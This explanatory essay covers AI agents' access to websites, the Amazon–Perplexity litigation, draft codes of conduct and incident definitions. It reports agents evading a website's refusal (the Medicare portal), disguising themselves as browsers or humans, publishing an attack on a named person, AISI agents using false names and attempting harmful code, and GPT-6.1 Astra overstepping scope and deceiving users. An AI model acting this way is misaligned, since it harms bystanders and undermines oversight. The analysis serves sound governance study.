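A lawsuit over a shopping agent tests these principles. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. In October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent has the permissions of the user it works for. Amazon sued in November under federal and California computer-crime laws.

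In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon customers' accounts, ruling that a customer's permission did not count as permission from Amazon. On 4 August an appeals court lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms.

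In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the judges held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether it had permission. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so in the judges' view the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable as accomplices.

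Smith limits the ruling to these facts. The ruling does not settle other claims, such as negligence, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. It also depends heavily on where the browser runs. If an agent used a browser on its developer's servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly, and a court might decide differently. A shopper might notice no difference between the two products, so the browser's location is a poor basis for a norm about who may send agents to which sites.

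The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At the start of December, the trial judge dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has finally decided whether Amazon may keep its customers' agents out.

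Each company is partly in the wrong under the three principles. Customers may shop at Amazon, so there is a strong presumption that they may send an agent. Amazon was open about its refusal, which counts in its favour. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have shown Amazon when a customer had switched the agent on. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

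Amazon's reasons for refusing look weaker. It argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers who use an agent have accepted that risk. It also warned of security flaws, but the appeals judges found this evidence limited because only one of the examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon. A milder measure, such as asking the customer to confirm each purchase, would probably deal with most of the danger. Amazon also sells its own AI agents and earns money from advertisements that an agent never looks at, so it has commercial reasons to exclude rivals.

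Amazon made its best argument in September, when it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. A spokeswoman compared such agents to food-delivery apps and said those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin). Pattison and colleagues would compare the agent to a browser, since shops don't choose their customers' browsers. Which comparison is better depends on whose interests the agent serves. A delivery app charges fees and decides which restaurants to show first. An agent that takes no payment from sellers and follows only its user's instructions is closer to a browser, but one whose maker profits from steering purchases is closer to a delivery app. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

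This suggests that a host should need a good reason to refuse an agent that acts within its user's own account and affects nobody else, such as one that books a class for a gym member. If an agent writes things that other people have to read, check or undo, the host should be free to refuse it without first proving harm. The two volunteers who run the musicians' directory, for example, don't have time to carry out a proportionality test on every agent that wants to edit it.

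### Forbidding full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They sort systems into levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, through models that choose tools and decide whether to continue, up to a fully autonomous system that writes and runs new code on its own. They prefer systems that leave people some control.

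Pattison and colleagues reply that they too want agents to stay within a delegated scope, carry credentials and serve their users loyally. They add that companies are already investing heavily in agents, so the open question is who gets access to websites. This reply answers the objection for a well-run shopping assistant, but it is weaker for someone who runs OpenClaw at home, because OpenClaw by default lets an agent run commands without approval, and nobody requires credentials.

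A ban would have to apply to developers and framework makers, since a hobbyist can't be expected to know which level a program belongs to. It would come too late for the tens of thousands of copies of OpenClaw already in circulation, but it could still change what most new users install.

The larger weakness is that an agent can be a nuisance without full autonomy. Bystanders are affected mainly by whether an agent can reach them without a person's approval. A system that can only send email, and can't write or run code, could still write to 500 strangers overnight. Sage's agents could have sent their thank-you notes with no ability to program. Meanwhile, an agent that writes and runs code all day on an isolated computer doesn't bother anyone outside it.

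Others would cap agency by degrees. Boddy and Joseph proposed in 2025 to measure how much agency a system has and set limits, which could differ from one field to another. A regulator would need to know what to measure. Chan and colleagues list four things that give a system more agency:

- its instructions leave more of the method open;
- it pursues goals more strongly;
- it acts more directly on the world;
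- it works towards its goals over a longer time.

An agent's degree of goal-seeking is hard for an operator to see, let alone set, while a time limit is easy to set. But a 24-hour limit would not have protected Shambaugh, since Rathbun attacked him eight hours into its run. It would have shortened AISI's worst run, which lasted 34 hours, without necessarily preventing the harm. Limiting direct action by requiring approval for every post would have worked in both cases, no matter how long the agents ran or how loosely their goals were worded.

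### Government frameworks

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is the most developed official guidance that deals only with agents. It covers limiting agents' autonomy and access, making people meaningfully accountable for what agents do, and helping staff use them responsibly. It is written for organisations that deploy agents rather than for individuals who run their own.

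In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative aimed at common technical standards for AI agents, including standards for security and identity. Pattison and colleagues reported that agents had only recently appeared in federal legislative documents, in a defence act of December 2025 and a House spending report of May 2026, and that they knew of no state legislation on agents.

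A voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice if hosts require it. Signing an agent's requests is optional, but if GitHub required accounts run by agents to use a standard signature, anyone who wanted an agent there would have to comply, including hobbyists who had never heard of the standard. Hosts are more likely to do this once one method works everywhere, since a small site can't support ten. The companies and officials who draft the standard therefore have a good deal of influence, and hobbyists have few people to represent them in that process.

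### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" in September 2026. It governs the behaviour of the company's own MAI models and places few rules on the people who run them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that the code ranks above an operator's policies, which rank above a user's instructions. Operators can adapt a model's behaviour but can't override the core limits, such as the bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations.

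The rules on human control matter more for shared spaces. A model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and it must stay within its authorised scope. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking a rule. OpenAI's agent did nearly the opposite in June, when the Medicare site refused its requests and it found another way in. Stopping at that point would have prevented the incident.

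The code would have done less about the other cases, because a single insulting blog post is not large-scale manipulation and an unwanted thank-you email is hardly an attempt to evade human oversight. Models should weigh the likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility of harm, which might lead a model to hold back an attack on a named person. But an operator who told the model to answer everybody without asking would still have widened its authorised scope.

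Nobody has trained a model on Microsoft's code of conduct yet. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and planned to publish a revised version in late 2026, to guide models from 2027 (ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It asked for advice on situations involving several agents and on wording too vague to evaluate. Microsoft would enforce the code itself through training and testing, so the code's effect would depend on how well the training works. AISI's experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to rely on training alone.

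Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct is part of the contract for its AI services, and customers must follow it in good faith. Under contracts like this, a supplier can directly cut off an operator who breaks the terms, but only if it notices the violation.

### Why an agent's operator might hide it

Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist after it admitted to being an agent. In Perplexity's dispute with Amazon, the appeals judges noted that an honest user-agent string for Perplexity's assistant "would allow Amazon to block the Assistant's access". Their ruling also reduced the risk under federal hacking law for a company in Perplexity's position whose agent doesn't declare itself.

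Websites have reasons to block every agent they recognise. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate from Cloudflare's data that scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. Platforms also told them that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. If a site can't tell scrapers from users' agents, blocking both is a sensible policy. But it also encourages honest operators to hide what their agents are, which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

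A small calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Let V be the value of a task to the operator, a the chance that a host admits an agent that declares itself, d the chance that it catches one that hides, and C the cost to the operator of getting caught, such as losing an account. Declaring the agent pays if

a × V > (1 − d) × V − d × C.

Suppose a task is worth $10 to an agent's operator. Hosts admit one in five declared agents and catch one in ten hidden ones, and an operator whose agent is caught earns nothing and loses $5. Declaring the agent is worth $2 on average (0.2 × 10), while hiding it is worth $8.50 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5). Operators who declare their agents give up $6.50 each time, so a disclosure norm will mostly attract people with strong principles.

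Hosts can change any of the three numbers:

| What changes | Starting value | Value at which declaring pays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declared agents that hosts admit | 20% | above 85% |
| Share of hidden agents that hosts catch | 10% | above 53% |
| Cost to the operator of getting caught | $5 | above $70 |

Catching more than half of hidden agents would be difficult when some imitate the mouse movements of human visitors and connect through ordinary home internet addresses. Harsher penalties work on people with something to lose. Most Amazon customers would not want to lose an account they have used for years, and a manager at the social network X threatened to ban anyone who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation there. But Rathbun's operator could have abandoned the account and opened another. If getting caught carries no penalty, declaring an agent is worthwhile only when hosts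 admit more than nine in ten declared agents, given the same chance of detection. So penalties are weakest against the anonymous private operators whom the codes already struggle to reach.

### What would make disclosure pay

The remaining choice is for hosts to admit more agents that declare themselves, though not necessarily on the same terms as people. A code-hosting site could let a declared agent submit one change at a time and hold the next until somebody had reviewed the first. A shop could let it search and fill a basket but leave payment to the customer. The operator gets most of the benefit of access, and the host gets an identifier it can use to limit or ban the agent. This helps the host even if agents are a nuisance, because limiting a declared agent is much easier than finding an undeclared one.

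Hosts could also offer declared agents a direct connection, unavailable to hidden ones, that returns a price or a list of free classes in one step. An agent that pretends to be a person has to click through pages made for people and get past the puzzles that keep bots out. The direct connection would be faster for the operator, and cheaper because the model would read a few lines of text instead of studying screenshots of a page. It would also put less load on the site.

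Agents could also pay the sites they visit. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to make tiny payments for what they read, and note that several companies already run marketplaces for this. A site that earns a cent from each declared visit has a reason to want more. Payment suits publishers who lose advertising income better than volunteers, who mostly want their free time back. It would also favour wealthier operators, so a small free allowance for each identifier would be sensible.

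Email needs a different arrangement because a recipient who learns that an agent wrote a message may well delete it. Providers could put declared agents' messages in a separate folder, which each person could read, ignore or switch off, and treat undeclared bulk messages as spam. Fewer people would read the declared messages than if they had passed as personal letters, but those who did would have chosen to. A sender with something useful to offer might prefer ten willing readers to 300 annoyed ones.

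Operators have little incentive to disclose their agents in communities that refuse all of them. A support group may want no agents at all, however well they behave, and r/changemyview had good reason to ban AI comments. The norm requires operators to accept the refusal and go elsewhere, and hosts have to catch those who won't. That will be easier if declared agents are welcome in plenty of other places, since fewer operators will then bother to hide theirs.

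### Whom the codes bind

Most of the proposals apply to companies. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a model on a home computer signs no contract with a supplier, and Singapore's framework and Microsoft's draft code largely do not apply to them. The rules of individual hosts are the main exception. Wikipedia's approval rules apply to anyone who runs a bot there, whatever software they use, and administrators can enforce them by blocking the account.

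| Proposal | Developer | Operator | Host | Who enforces it | Does it bind private operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' three measures | Identify, monitor and log the agents it runs for users | Accept some loss of privacy | Use identifiers to recognise agents | Nobody yet | No, but companies they rely on could apply it to them |
| Signed requests | Sign its agents' requests | Make a key if the agent runs at home | Check signatures and set limits for each key | Each host | Only where a host insists |
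| Pattison and colleagues' three principles | Make agents identify themselves | Stay within what they may do in person | Disclose its rules and restrict agents only for concrete harm | Partly the Federal Trade Commission, otherwise new laws | Not yet |
| Mitchell and colleagues' ban | Build no fully autonomous agents | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nobody yet | No, but it would limit what they can get |
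| Singapore's framework | Limit agents' powers when it deploys them itself | Limit autonomy and access, and decide when a person must approve | Nothing specific | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No |
| US standards work | Help to write standards and follow them | Use products that follow them | Accept the same standards | Nobody, unless hosts require them | Only where a host insists |
| Microsoft's draft code | Train its models to respect limits and accept shutdown | Work within limits they can't override | Nothing specific | Microsoft | No, it binds the model they use |
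| Microsoft's customer terms | Nothing specific | Follow the terms in good faith | Nothing specific | Microsoft, by contract | Only its customers |

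## Whether careless release is a safety failure

Most of the proposed codes apply to the companies that train AI models, and staff at those companies mainly investigate incidents they consider safety failures. If an operator's carelessness counts as one, developers, database editors and regulators have reason to record the case and look for its causes. Otherwise, the matter is between the operator and whoever the agent bothered. People who agree on every fact about MJ Rathbun can still disagree about whether it was a safety failure, because the term has a narrow and a broad meaning.

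### Two readings

On the narrow reading, a deployment-safety failure happens when the model or its safeguards don't behave as specified. On the broad reading, any foreseeable harm from how someone deployed the system counts, even if the model worked exactly as its developer intended.

Both readings count the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal as a safety failure. OpenAI didn't intend the model to get around a website's refusal, and its logs already contained similar attempts, so the harm was foreseeable. The readings give different answers for Sage's Christmas emails. The agents sent polite thank-you notes to strangers, which was roughly what Sage had asked for. They ignored the rule that an act counted only if the recipient appreciated it, but Pike was angry about receiving the note at all, and no instruction prohibited sending it.

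The narrow reading can also cover a case that the broad one leaves out, in which the safeguards are inadequate even though the operator isn't careless. For example, an operator might approve every message and watch the agent live, and the agent might still leak a file by a route nobody thought of.

Applying the narrow reading requires a specification, and people don't always consult the one they have. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a model that posted something externally despite instructions not to. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicit instructions outrank anything embedded in the task, and the model should ask before a costly or irreversible action if the instructions are ambiguous. The post points out that OpenAI's public account of the incident never mentions the Model Spec.

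Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is even less likely to trace a failure to a written rule. His closest equivalent to a specification is the agent's personality file. Rathbun's file told the agent not to be an asshole, not to leak private things and not to stand down, so the attack on Shambaugh violated one instruction but arguably followed another.

### Three kinds of definition

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, researchers and governments had not agreed on what an AI incident is. The paper defined incidents by their effects and included near misses. Under that definition, harm from a careless operator's agent counts as an incident, just as harm from a faulty model does.

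*Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Because the definition lists "use" separately from "malfunction", an event can count as an incident even when nothing malfunctioned. The definition also doesn't require that anyone could have foreseen the harm, so it is wider than the broad reading in that respect.

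But the harm has to be an injury to health, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Wasting a minute of a stranger's time doesn't count. Shambaugh would have to argue that the attack violated his rights or harmed a community. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separately defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident. An unwatched agent with an email account might count as a hazard before it emails anyone, if it could plausibly cause one of those harms.

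The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, comes closest to the broad reading. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They also count human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so a missing approval step can be part of what went wrong.

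The AI Incident Database excludes "ordinary friction", such as a user's annoyance or a service going offline, but a brief injury to someone's reputation can qualify. Its editors accepted the Rathbun case, listing OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers and an unknown person as the deployer. Listing Moltbook as a developer is odd, because it is a forum that agents join.

Atherton and McGregor's rule on near harm seems to fit the tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An event counts as near harm if something independent of the system prevented the harm, but usually not if a built-in safeguard did. A maintainer outside AISI refused the agent's harmful code, so the attempt would probably count, though it probably would not have if AISI's own monitor had blocked the proposal. The distinction is sensible because an operator who stops an agent's bad message in time has done what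 bystanders could reasonably ask.

OpenAI's policies use different thresholds for different purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, concerns severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. None of the six agent episodes comes near that. A separate internal plan for responding to safety incidents covers much more, and staff then decide which incidents the law requires them to report.

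On 16 September 2026, OpenAI also published a voluntary policy on reporting misalignment, which it defines as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). That definition is very close to the narrow reading. One of the first six reports, from October 2025, concerns a model being tested on its ability to cite public data. When it couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). The database editors would normally leave out such a failure if it stayed within testing, while OpenAI's definition would leave out unwanted emails from a model that was following its instructions.

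### What the label changes

An episode on a German wiki illustrates the definition's practical effects. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI knew that its agents had been writing there but didn't tell the public. It later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). OpenAI promised rules for such cases only after the researchers published their findings.

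Under those rules, any employee can flag a possible case. Investigators then ask what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need slightly more investigation within twelve. It sets no deadline for complex cases, which are most likely to involve telling outsiders, so the Medicare break-in could still have taken months to disclose.

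A private operator has no safety team, so calling his careless release a safety failure would not prompt an internal review. It would still give editors of incident databases a reason to record the case and developers of agent frameworks a reason to study it. OpenClaw's developers, for example, can read a public report and change a default setting.

### Why the way people run agents belongs in safety work

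Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece* reports that Shambaugh called the attack on him a case study of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild". If the operator's account is true, the attack required only ordinary settings. Someone who tests the same model without the operator's personality file and instructions could miss the danger.

An operator's choices can greatly affect how much harm an agent causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 100, and an approval step catches nine in ten of those attempts. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent makes 100 harmful attempts and ten succeed. Without the approval step, all 100 succeed. Retraining the model to attempt harm half as often would then only reduce that number to 50. Research on reducing harm to strangers should therefore cover both the model and how people run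 it.

OpenAI already treats its own releases as a safety matter. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. An operator who switches off those controls removes a safety layer, and it is hard to see why that should count as a safety matter inside OpenAI but not when someone runs an agent at home.

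The missing precautions were also easy to take and familiar. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* quotes a lawyer, Everett Lupton, who recommends several of them to AI companies. In Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, Sage says it responded late because its agents had only recently begun mass-emailing and it hadn't "grappled with" this before, but the emails in November had already given it reason to.

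An operator can be careless without being able to foresee exactly what an agent would do. As in negligence law, the question is whether they could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. This judgment still calls for caution, because most accidents look easy to avoid in hindsight.

### Objections and replies

**Careless release is plain negligence.** On this view, the law already covers carelessness, and a careless release doesn't show a fault in the agent any more than forgetting the handbrake shows a fault in the car. Loris Degioanni, who founded the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call autonomy is "agents filling in the blanks we leave for them". If so, proponents of this view can argue that the operator left the blanks and should answer for them.

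Someone who releases an agent carelessly should be held responsible, but a case can be both negligence and a safety failure. A finding of negligence determines who pays, while calling something a safety failure is a reason to find out how it happened and make it less likely. People who work on road safety study crashes caused by drivers as well as those caused by bad brakes, and many cars now beep at a driver who hasn't fastened the seat belt. An approval prompt in OpenClaw would work much like that reminder. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn that an AI system can be "implicated" in harm without being solely responsible for it.

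Calling careless release a safety failure stretches the term to cover nuisance emails. If the term applies to both an unwanted thank-you note and the break-in at Hugging Face, people learn very little from it, and a reporting office could be overwhelmed by complaints about spam.

Requiring a minimum level of harm solves most of this. The database editors exclude ordinary friction, which would rule out one email to one person. They can also treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, so 150 emails from the same project would produce at most one entry. Sage's emails would still be borderline, because they took only a few hours of other people's time in total. It would be reasonable to call the release careless and leave it out of the database. A threshold of 50 deaths would be far too high, since it would also exclude Shambaugh's case.

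Calling careless release a safety failure could shift blame away from developers, which is a serious worry. A company could answer every complaint by saying that its model was fine and the customer had set it up badly. Anthropic first described the intrusions in its own tests as closer to an operational failure, then concluded two months later that its models had been reckless. If it had closed the case in July, it would have missed the models' part in the intrusions.

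Investigators can avoid this by recording the model's fault and the operator's fault separately, as the database does with its fields for developers and deployers. It also helps that developers are often the operators. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the recent incidents with rogue agents have largely come from companies' internal evaluations, not from customers. In those cases, a finding of careless release puts more blame on the developer.

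Calling careless release a safety failure may deter hobbyists and open research. Sage published its agents' transcripts, which let Willison reconstruct what had happened to Pike. An operator that kept everything private might never have had to explain anything. If publishing transcripts gets a researcher labeled unsafe, others may publish less, and hobbyists may stop experimenting with agents.

Treating careless release as a safety failure will discourage some experimentation and disclosure, which is a real drawback. The precautions themselves deter very little, since a hobbyist can still learn a great deal by running an agent on a closed machine or approving its first messages. Editors can reduce the penalty on openness by stating when an operator disclosed the problem voluntarily. A database of public reports contains the operators who were open or got caught, so Sage's appearance in one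 wouldn't show that it was more careless than operators who never appear.

On balance, the broad reading is more useful, provided that it applies only above a minimum level of harm and that calling a case a safety failure doesn't settle who was to blame. The narrow reading is still better for deciding whether to retrain a model.

### Four questions

The following test is this reference's own, and no database or standards body has adopted it.

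1. Was harm to bystanders foreseeable?
2. Was a cheap precaution available?
3. Could outsiders identify the agent's operator and stop the agent?
4. Did the operator act at the first warning?

A release is careless if harm was foreseeable and the operator skipped an easy precaution. A careless release is also a safety failure if it harms someone, or nearly does, beyond ordinary friction. The failure is worse if the operator is anonymous or slow to respond, because the harm lasts longer.

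| Episode | Harm foreseeable? | Cheap precaution available? | Could outsiders identify and stop it? | Acted at the first warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Yes, after November's emails | Yes, approving first messages | They could identify Sage, but could only ask it to stop | No, though it acted within a day of Pike's email |
| OpenClaw agents and Moltbook | Partly, since most owners sent agents there on purpose but the agents also acted elsewhere | Yes, safer defaults and a rate limit | Rarely, though Moltbook could close the site | Moltbook reset every key, and owners varied |
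| MJ Rathbun | Yes, once the operator told it to answer strangers without asking | Yes, reading posts before publication | No | No, the agent ran for six more days |
| TomWikiAssist | Yes, its operator expected mistakes | Yes, asking permission or reading one article at a time | Yes, administrators blocked it | No, and he may have made it harder to stop |
| AISI's tests | Yes, with filters off and a hacking task | Yes, network controls that AISI already used elsewhere | Not easily, because the agents used false names | Yes, within an hour of the alert |
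| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Yes, given the attempts in May | Yes, stored copies of web pages | No, and the host hadn't noticed | No, it missed the May attempts and later waited about 29 days to tell the host |

The answers about foreseeable harm and easy precautions are nearly the same for all six episodes, partly because people heard of these episodes only after something had gone wrong. It is also easy by now to show that harm was foreseeable. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) already warned that fully autonomous agents posed significant risks in complex real-world settings. Careful releases can still pass the test, which would be useless if every release failed it. The ZMap researchers' scans, for example, would pass because of the practices they followed.

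The answers about outsiders and warnings vary more. Wikipedia's administrators were able to stop TomWikiAssist because they had a rule about bots and the power to block accounts. AISI did badly before the alarm but well after it, while Rathbun's operator did badly both before and after.

### Where the episodes differ

The episodes are hard to rank by severity because the worst attempt and the worst outcome happened in different ones. AISI's agent tried to put harmful code into real software, which could have affected everyone who used it, but the attempt failed. Rathbun's post was a much smaller act, yet Shambaugh told Rathbun's operator that the affair had upended his life. Ranking the episodes only by the damage done would put AISI's near the bottom and understate how serious the attempt was.

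None of the known operators meant to harm anyone, although some people flooded Moltbook with comments on purpose. AI incidents typically happen without intent to harm. Coders judged 72 cases in one set from the AI Incident Database to be accidents, so a definition of safety failure that required bad intent would leave out many cases. Intent still matters for classifying incidents, because an attack that Rathbun's operator had secretly ordered would be misuse, not carelessness.

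Who held control varied the most. The database classifies a party as responsible if it had operational control of the system or control over whoever did. OpenAI and AISI controlled their agents' machines and internet connections, and could shut everything down at once. Sage could do the same with one message or a change to the prompt. In the OpenClaw cases, the developers who chose the defaults shared control with thousands of owners who may not have known them. It is fair to expect more from an operator with full control, especially when it employs security staff.

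So many people may have skipped precautions because they didn't think of what they were doing as a release. Jacobs thought he was improving an encyclopedia, Rathbun's operator described a social experiment, AISI was running a test, and OpenAI was training and evaluating a model that it didn't plan to release. A company releasing a product usually goes through some kind of checklist, but none of these activities would have prompted one, even though it makes no difference to bystanders what the operator calls the activity.

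### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its actions to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests had found more deception in the model than in its predecessor.

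The model sometimes kept working on a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). It was also less "lazy", meaning it gave up on tasks less often. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that a model that pushes on when it "hits friction" is more useful but more likely to overstep. The Medicare agent also met friction when a website refused it.

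In a hypothetical example, an old model finishes 900 of 1,000 tasks and oversteps in two, while a new one finishes 950 and oversteps in four. Users get 50 more finished tasks, but strangers may bear much of the harm from the two extra oversteps, and they have no easy way to complain because they aren't customers. A company that listened only to its users would probably release the new model. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a model that had improved in the way its customers would notice most.

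The decision is good evidence that OpenAI treats overstepping as a safety failure even before it has hurt anyone. This is the narrow reading, since the model fell short of OpenAI's standard, but that standard covers the same behaviour that harmed bystanders in the Medicare case. The decision is weaker evidence about careless release, because OpenAI was judging the model and not how any operator would run it. A model that stayed within scope could still send 300 emails if someone asked it to.

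OpenAI's line also depends on the stage of development. Jain said that the company wants development to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. ITPro reports that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, though most of the known incidents began in internal work. According to its November account, OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training, started monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These measures govern how OpenAI's own staff run a model, so the company has moved some way towards the broad reading in its own work.

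Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The same objection applies to OpenAI's reporting rules, under which its own staff decide which cases to publish. Outsiders could check such decisions more easily if companies published the test results and the standard that a model had missed. They would then also learn when a company had released a model that only just met the standard.
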